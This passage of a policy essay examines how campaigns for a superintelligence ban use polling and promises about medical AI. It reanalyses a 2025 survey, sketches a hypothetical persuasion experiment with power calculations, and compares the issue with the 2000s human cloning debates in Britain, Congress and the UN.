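At the launch, Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes all respondents except the 5% who wanted developers to build the technology as quickly as possible. Many of the 95% had not chosen anything like a prohibition.

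| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is safe and controllable | About 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Remainder | About 4% |

The 11% who would leave the matter to normal business processes are hard to count as opponents of a race, because companies are racing through those processes. The ambiguous group and the remainder may not have a settled view. About 64% clearly rejected present development, a large majority that would have supported Tegmark's point well enough.

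Other answers in the same poll also make the 5% look low. Respondents rated several approaches to advanced AI separately, including unrestricted development. Among people with the lowest knowledge scores, 39% supported it. They make up 15% of adults, so their support alone comes to almost 6% of all adults.

People who rate each approach separately can also support approaches that contradict one another. Among respondents who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, their most popular approach, so at least a few must have supported both. Most people probably agreed with whatever sounded reasonable as they read it. This is a reason for caution about the findings that 73% of all adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe.

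That second 64% is easily confused with the 64% who oppose developing superhuman AI for now or for good, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Hardin's press release describes all of the latter group as wanting to wait for scientific agreement on safety, though nearly half had said superhuman AI should never be developed. Those people's view is closer to the permanent ban that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed than to the Statement, and a promise that superintelligence may bring cures later would mean little to them.

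Journalists made further changes when they reported the numbers. Dupré, in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon*, reported for the news site Futurism that only 5% of Americans favoured the rapid and unregulated development of "advanced AI tools". Campaigners use "tools" for the AI they think people should want. Dupré also quoted Aguirre's praise of AI tools from the press release, so the word had opposite associations within one article. She presumably used it as most people do, for any AI product. One article can't show how readers in general understand the word, but a promise to protect "tools" will not reassure anyone who thinks ChatGPT and superintelligence are both tools.

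### An experiment on the promise

To find out how the promise affects audiences, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear it or not, and then to hear an opponent attack it or not. All four groups would read about the same proposal to ban superintelligence.

One group reads only the proposal to ban superintelligence. A second group also reads that medical and scientific AI would continue. The other two groups each read one of these versions, followed by an opponent's argument that nobody can draw the line between permitted and forbidden AI, so the ban would catch systems that doctors need. Everyone then says whether they support the ban.

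The table shows three invented sets of results, giving the percentage who support the ban in each group.

| Group | Promise defuses the objection | Promise wears off | Promise backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Proposal and attack | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Proposal and promise | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Proposal, promise and attack | 50 | 44 | 40 |

Without the promise, the campaign always loses six points when attacked. If the promise defuses the objection, the campaign still loses six points but keeps everything it gained from the promise. If the promise backfires, the campaign loses 16 points and ends up four points worse off than if it had never mentioned medicine. Statisticians call the extra ten-point loss an interaction, because the effect of the attack depends on whether people heard the promise.

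An interaction alone does not prove the exposure claim. When the promise merely wears off, the attack lowers support by 12 points instead of six, which is an interaction of six points. But the campaign still ends with 44% support, the same as it would have had without the promise. Researchers therefore also have to compare the two groups that heard the attack. The promise has done harm only if the group that heard it ends up with lower support.

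Interactions take a lot of people to detect, because each of the four percentages has its own sampling error. If about half of each group supports the ban, the standard error of the interaction is 1/√n, where n is the number of people per group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real interaction at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need it to be about 2.8 standard errors. For an interaction of five points:

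n = (2.8 / 0.05)² = 3,136

The experiment needs about 3,100 people in each group, or 12,500 in total, more than six times the sample in the institute's poll. With 500 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect only an interaction of 12.5 points or more, which would be unusually large by the standards of O'Keefe and Hoeken's review. If an experiment that small found nothing, it would be weak evidence that the promise is safe. The larger sample would also detect a difference of about 3.5 points between the two groups that heard the attack, enough to reveal the hypothetical backfire.

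A fair test of the exposure claim needs two more groups. When a campaign makes no promise, opponents may simply say that the ban would delay cures. If that objection does more damage than the argument about boundaries, the promise could help the campaign just by drawing opponents into the less damaging argument. Both additional groups should therefore hear the proposal and the objection about cures, but only one should also hear the promise. That brings the total to about 18,800 people.

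The researchers would also need several versions of each text, as Allen and colleagues had, because O'Keefe and Hoeken's results vary enough that a single wording could easily mislead. They could write ten lines about health that give no evidence and ten short explanations that do, such as how little computation AlphaFold needed, and assign people to them at random. Some versions should include Aguirre's admission that cures would take longer, and others should promise to spare only medical AI that people direct. The researchers should question people again at least three weeks later, because a campaign needs the reassurance to last.

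The attack must also fit the ban that people read about. The claim that the law would forbid a biology model because the model could help design a weapon is a reasonable criticism of the Sanders-Casar bill but not of the Statement, which does not restrict precursors. Pairing that attack with the Statement would show how well a misleading attack works, which is useful for a campaign to know, but it would not test whether the campaign's promise is sound.

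Even with the full sample, the most interesting voters, those ambivalent about superhuman AI, would be hard to study. If they make up 16% of people, as in the institute's poll, each group of 3,100 would contain only about 500 of them, so an interaction among them would again have to reach 12.5 points to be detected.

Lawmakers are harder still to study. Even if all 650 members of the British House of Commons took part in the four-group experiment, the researchers could reliably detect only an interaction of about 22 points or more. Past debates in which lawmakers had to decide whether a prohibition should spare medical research are probably a better guide to how they would react.

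## How human cloning bans handled medical research

Max Tegmark compares superintelligence to human cloning, which he says governments restricted without ruining the rest of biotechnology. His comparison leaves out a long argument about medical research. Almost every legislator wanted to stop people from cloning babies, but many scientists and patients' groups wanted to clone human embryos for research. Between 2000 and 2005 the British parliament, the US Congress and the United Nations each had to decide whether a ban should spare that research, with very different results.

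### One technique with two uses

Cloning a baby and cloning an embryo for research begin with the same step, nuclear transfer. A scientist removes the nucleus of an egg and replaces it with one from a body cell, such as a skin cell. If the egg starts to divide, it becomes an embryo with almost the same DNA as the person who gave the body cell. In 1996 scientists in Scotland used nuclear transfer to produce Dolly the sheep, their only lamb from 277 attempts.

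In reproductive cloning, a doctor would put the cloned embryo into a woman's womb. In research cloning, which supporters call therapeutic cloning, a scientist takes the embryo apart after five or six days, when it has about 100 cells, and grows stem cells from it. These can turn into nerve, heart or other tissue. Because they would carry the patient's own DNA, the immune system should not reject them after a transplant, according to *Human Cloning* (2006), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

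For the first five days of a cloned embryo's development, nobody can tell from the laboratory work whether a scientist is making a baby or studying diabetes. People who wanted to ban cloning for both reproduction and research argued that nobody could enforce a ban on cloning babies alone, since any laboratory with cloned embryos could pass one to a fertility clinic. People who wanted to protect research answered that a law can punish the separate act of putting an embryo in a womb. General-purpose AI raises a similar problem, because a training run that gives biologists a better assistant may also bring a company closer to superintelligence.

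Many opponents of research cloning also believed that destroying a human embryo is wrong, even to cure a disease, so no enforcement could have satisfied them.

### Britain licensed the research

British scientists had been experimenting on embryos legally for ten years under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990. They could study an embryo for up to 14 days, for one of five purposes such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage. A regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), had to license each project, and could do so only if the work was impossible without embryos. Between 1991 and 1998, researchers used 48,000 embryos that couples had donated after fertility treatment.

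In December 2000 the government asked MPs to add research into serious disease and into how embryos develop to the permitted purposes for embryo research. Yvette Cooper, the health minister who presented the regulations, told the House of Commons that nuclear transfer was already legal for the five existing purposes, according to the UK Parliament record. On her account, MPs were only adding to the reasons for doing it. The Christian Institute, which opposed the change, described the same vote in *Human Cloning vote* as a decision on "whether to legalise human cloning" for experiments. Both descriptions were defensible, since hardly any scientists had a reason to clone embryos until the new purposes were added.

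MPs voted without instructions from their parties and approved the change by 366 to 174 on 19 December. The following month, the House of Lords voted 212 to 92 against waiting until a committee of peers had studied cloning, according to UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2000* (2001).

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, but a cloned embryo is never fertilised. In November 2001 the ProLife Alliance, which opposed embryo research, persuaded a High Court judge that the Act therefore did not cover cloned embryos. The ruling removed both the controls on cloning for research and the ban on cloning a baby. Within three weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. Higher courts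 later overturned the judge's ruling, so research cloning still required a licence. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority granted the first one, to a team in Newcastle, in August 2004.

Parliament had not foreseen the cloning of Dolly the sheep when it passed the 1990 Act, and a definition of superintelligence could go out of date in the same way. Parliament could fix the problem quickly because MPs agreed on what they wanted to forbid. The step they banned, placing a cloned embryo in a womb, is also easy to recognise, and researchers looking for a diabetes treatment would not take it by accident.

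### Congress agreed about babies and still passed nothing

Not long after February 2003, the Center for Public Integrity counted about 44 bills on human cloning that members of Congress had introduced. It found widespread agreement on outlawing reproductive cloning but a stalemate over research.

The most successful bill, by the Florida Republican Dave Weldon, banned cloning both for making babies and for research. Scientists who cloned an embryo for research could go to prison for ten years and have to pay at least $1 million. The bill also banned imports of any product made from a cloned embryo, so an American patient could not have received a treatment that British scientists developed this way. The Los Angeles Times' *House Approves Strict Ban on Human Cloning* (2001) reported that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 265 to 162 on 31 July 2001. The same day, members voted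 249 to 178 against a substitute that would have banned cloned babies but spared research. The biotechnology industry supported the substitute, according to Baptist Press. The industry had no plans to clone babies, so it could evidently accept a ban that spared its research.

Weldon's bill assured scientists that it would not restrict any research it did not specifically prohibit, according to Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 302* (2001). Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, told the House that this exception was "meaningless", according to the Congressional Record's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2001* (2001). She had a point, because the bill prohibited exactly the research in dispute. This is a clear example of the attack that the exposure claim predicts, in which an opponent argues that a ban's promise to science protects nothing. But the bill passed by more than a hundred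 votes. Most members who voted for it probably did not need the promise, because they thought that research on cloned embryos was wrong.

On 27 February 2003, the House again passed the total ban, by 241 to 155, and again rejected the version that spared research, by 231 to 174, according to BioCentury's *House passes cloning ban* (2003). The rejected version would also have expired after ten years (Congressional Research Service, 2004).

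In the Senate, Sam Brownback proposed a total ban like Weldon's, while Orrin Hatch, also a conservative Republican, proposed to ban only reproductive cloning. Neither side had enough votes to win, and the House bills died in the Senate. In June 2007, after Democrats had taken control of Congress, the House rejected a bill that would have punished only people who implanted a cloned embryo. Supporters of a total ban disliked it because it let scientists make cloned embryos as long as none were born. Congress has never passed a federal ban on cloning a baby, although hardly any member would defend the practice.

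By April 2006, thirteen states had banned reproductive cloning. Six of them also banned research cloning, while California and New Jersey expressly allowed it.

### The United Nations settled for a declaration

France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. Every government that took part opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about cloning for research. Costa Rica, with American support, wanted the treaty to ban all human cloning, while Belgium led the countries that wanted each government to decide about research for itself. The Associated Press's *U.N. Divided* (2005) reported that supporters of a total ban always had more votes, but never enough for a broad consensus or a binding treaty.

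In November 2004 diplomats gave up on a treaty and began work on a nonbinding declaration. It called on governments to outlaw all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government that thinks research cloning is compatible with human dignity can read this as allowing it. South Africa's representative called the language deliberately ambiguous and abstained. The British representative voted against the declaration because others might read it as a total ban.

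The legal committee approved the declaration on human cloning in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). Shortly before that vote, a Belgian proposal to replace the paragraph on prohibition failed by three votes. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. President George W. Bush applauded it, and American diplomats had worked for it behind the scenes, according to The Washington Times (2005).

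Norway and Canada voted against the United Nations declaration on human cloning, although both already banned research cloning at home. Norway's representative saw no merit in a non-binding text without consensus. According to the UN's record, Britain's representative blamed the "intransigence" of countries that refused to let others permit controlled research, and Singapore's said the original initiative had been "hijacked". By holding out for a ban that included research cloning, its supporters lost a treaty against cloned babies that every government would probably have accepted.

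### How each side used cures

Supporters of research cloning talked about patients. Cooper told MPs about a boy paralysed in a rugby match and a woman with Parkinson's disease who struggled to sing nursery rhymes to her children. She also said that nobody could guarantee a breakthrough or know whether it would take one year or twenty. Charities for Parkinson's disease, diabetes, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and cancer backed the regulations.

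On 2 November 2004 California voters approved Proposition 71, the California Stem Cell Research and Cures Initiative, by about 59% to 41%. It let the state borrow $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years, and allowed state money for research cloning but not for reproductive cloning. Robert Klein, a property developer whose son has diabetes, led the campaign. In one television advertisement the actor Christopher Reeve, who had been paralysed in a riding accident and died that October, asked people to vote for it. The measure won with both a promise of cures and a ban on funding the use people feared, but the result doesn't show how Americans in general would have voted, because the campaign far outspent its opponents and California is friendlier to embryo research than most states.

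Opponents answered that patients did not need cloned embryos, because doctors could use adult stem cells, which can come from bone marrow, for example, and do not require destroying an embryo. During the 2001 House debate, members entered into the record articles with titles such as "Research Is Newest 'Cure-All' Craze" and "Team Uses Primate's Own Cells To Repair Spinal Cord Injury", according to the Congressional Record's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act*.

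People who opposed embryo research for other reasons also claimed that medicine could manage with adult stem cells. Cooper told MPs that several leading researchers on adult stem cells disagreed. One of them, Julia Polak, thought adult cells would very probably never reach their potential without research on embryonic ones. Cooper accepted that an MP could call embryo research wrong and hope for the best from adult cells. But she warned opponents that they could not support all the most exciting breakthroughs and still vote against the regulations. Anthony Aguirre, who also has other reasons for opposing superintelligence, similarly argues that scientists with AI tools can do without it.

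Some opponents of research cloning in the United States did admit that stopping it could mean losing medical benefits. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised Bush, voted by 10 to 7 in 2002 for a four-year moratorium on research cloning. Its report accepted that the research might bring relief to millions of people. The majority said they also wanted to leave their children a society that respects moral limits.

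British law could also handle the dispute without anyone having to predict the science. If adult stem cells proved good enough, the HFEA would have to refuse licences for embryo research, because embryos would no longer be necessary. A law on superintelligence could include a similar test, allowing researchers to use a restricted general-purpose model only after showing that a narrower one would not be enough. Under ControlAI's draft bill, by contrast, intended benefits do not excuse a project.

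The science took longer than supporters of research cloning had hoped. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk announced he had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos, including cells that matched individual patients, but his university found he had fabricated the results. Scientists did not obtain such cells until 2013, and no regulator seems to have approved a treatment based on them.

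By then there was an alternative to research cloning. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, and the following year he and an American group did the same with human cells. In principle, patients could have matching tissue without anyone cloning an embryo. The opponents were partly right that medicine could do without research cloning, although the substitute was not adult stem cells. Yamanaka had found the right genes by studying what keeps embryonic stem cells flexible, much as Cooper had predicted. But his early work used mouse cells, so a ban on cloning human embryos would not have stopped it.

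Aguirre can take some encouragement from this history, because it shows that a substitute can turn up that nobody could name when lawmakers voted. But in this case the substitute came from research close to the forbidden kind, and it would probably have come later if lawmakers had banned all work on embryonic stem cells. A superintelligence ban that strictly limits precursors could likewise restrict the research most likely to make superintelligence unnecessary for medicine.

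### Why Britain succeeded

Britain already had a regulator, the HFEA, which had licensed embryo research for a decade under a familiar 14-day limit. MPs could consider whether they trusted it instead of designing a new one. Some had doubts, and one complained that it was behaving like a lobby group. In the United States, Congress had stopped federal funding for most embryo research, and private laboratories worked under little federal supervision. The Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over attempts to clone a human being, but some lawyers doubted that a cloned embryo counted as a drug. American legislators who wanted to permit research could not cite an equally established regulator.

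The lack of a regulator does not by itself explain the United Nations' failure. The UN could not license anything, but it could have left the decision to national governments, as Belgium proposed. Canada also banned research cloning without long experience of licensing it.

Agreement on what research to permit also mattered. Parliament had accepted some embryo research in 1990, and Cooper argued that anyone who supported experiments for contraception should support them for Parkinson's disease. The majority was large, though almost a third of the MPs who voted said no. In Congress and at the UN, people who agreed on banning the cloning of babies had never agreed on whether to allow the cloning of embryos for research.

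The main difference was probably how much power supporters of a total ban had. In Britain they fought the regulations in parliament and the law in court, but they lacked the votes to block the regulations, and Commons procedure did not let them amend the text into a total ban. In Washington they controlled the House and had the president's support. They preferred no ban to one that allowed research, while their opponents in the Senate preferred no ban to one that stopped it. At the UN each group was large enough to prevent a treaty.

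Three cases are too few to separate these causes. If the third is the most important, campaigners against superintelligence have less to fear from critics such as Dean Ball than the American cloning debate might suggest. The people who attacked the line between banned and permitted research in 2001 wanted a broader ban. Most people who attack such a line for AI oppose any ban, so they will vote against a superintelligence bill however carefully the line is drawn.

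The greater danger is a split among supporters. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want a permanent ban and a pause on advanced AI, while the Statement's signatories include people who want to reach superintelligence safely. If each group rejected the other's bill, Congress might pass neither, as happened with cloning. Casar's interest in a "skinny bill" suggests that he would accept less than he asked for. Compromise was much harder for people who considered research cloning to be killing. Campaigners against superintelligence also agree more about what should stay legal than campaigners against cloning did, since hardly anyone thinks that predicting a protein's shape is wrong in itself.

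### Limits of the comparison

No large company was trying to clone babies. The people who said they wanted to were a few fertility doctors and Clonaid, a company founded by a religious sect. Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl in December 2002 but never proved it. Research cloning also attracted little money. Advanced Cell Technology, the American company that announced the first cloned human embryos in 2001, suspended its work in 2004 for lack of funds. A ban on superintelligence would prohibit the declared goal of some of the world's most valuable technology companies. They would have far more reason than the cloning groups did to challenge the ban's definitions in court and to describe a general-purpose model as a medical one.

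Opponents of research cloning called it a slippery slope, because scientists who practised making embryos would help anyone who wanted to make a baby. But the disaster they feared was a cloned child, who might be sick or suffer from being a copy. If someone broke the law, the police could arrest them and parliament could tighten the rules. Campaigners such as Malo Bourgon fear that the first superintelligence could kill everyone, leaving nobody to tighten the rules. They therefore cannot wait for the equivalent of implanting an embryo before they intervene, and the earlier they intervene, the more medical research they affect.

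Lawmakers regulating cloning could also base a limit on a visible stage of embryo development. At about 14 days an embryo develops the primitive streak, the first sign of a body plan, which scientists can see under a microscope. The British rule let research continue up to that point. Nobody has found a comparable marker in the training of an AI model, so any limit on computation or ability will rest on a guess about where the danger begins.
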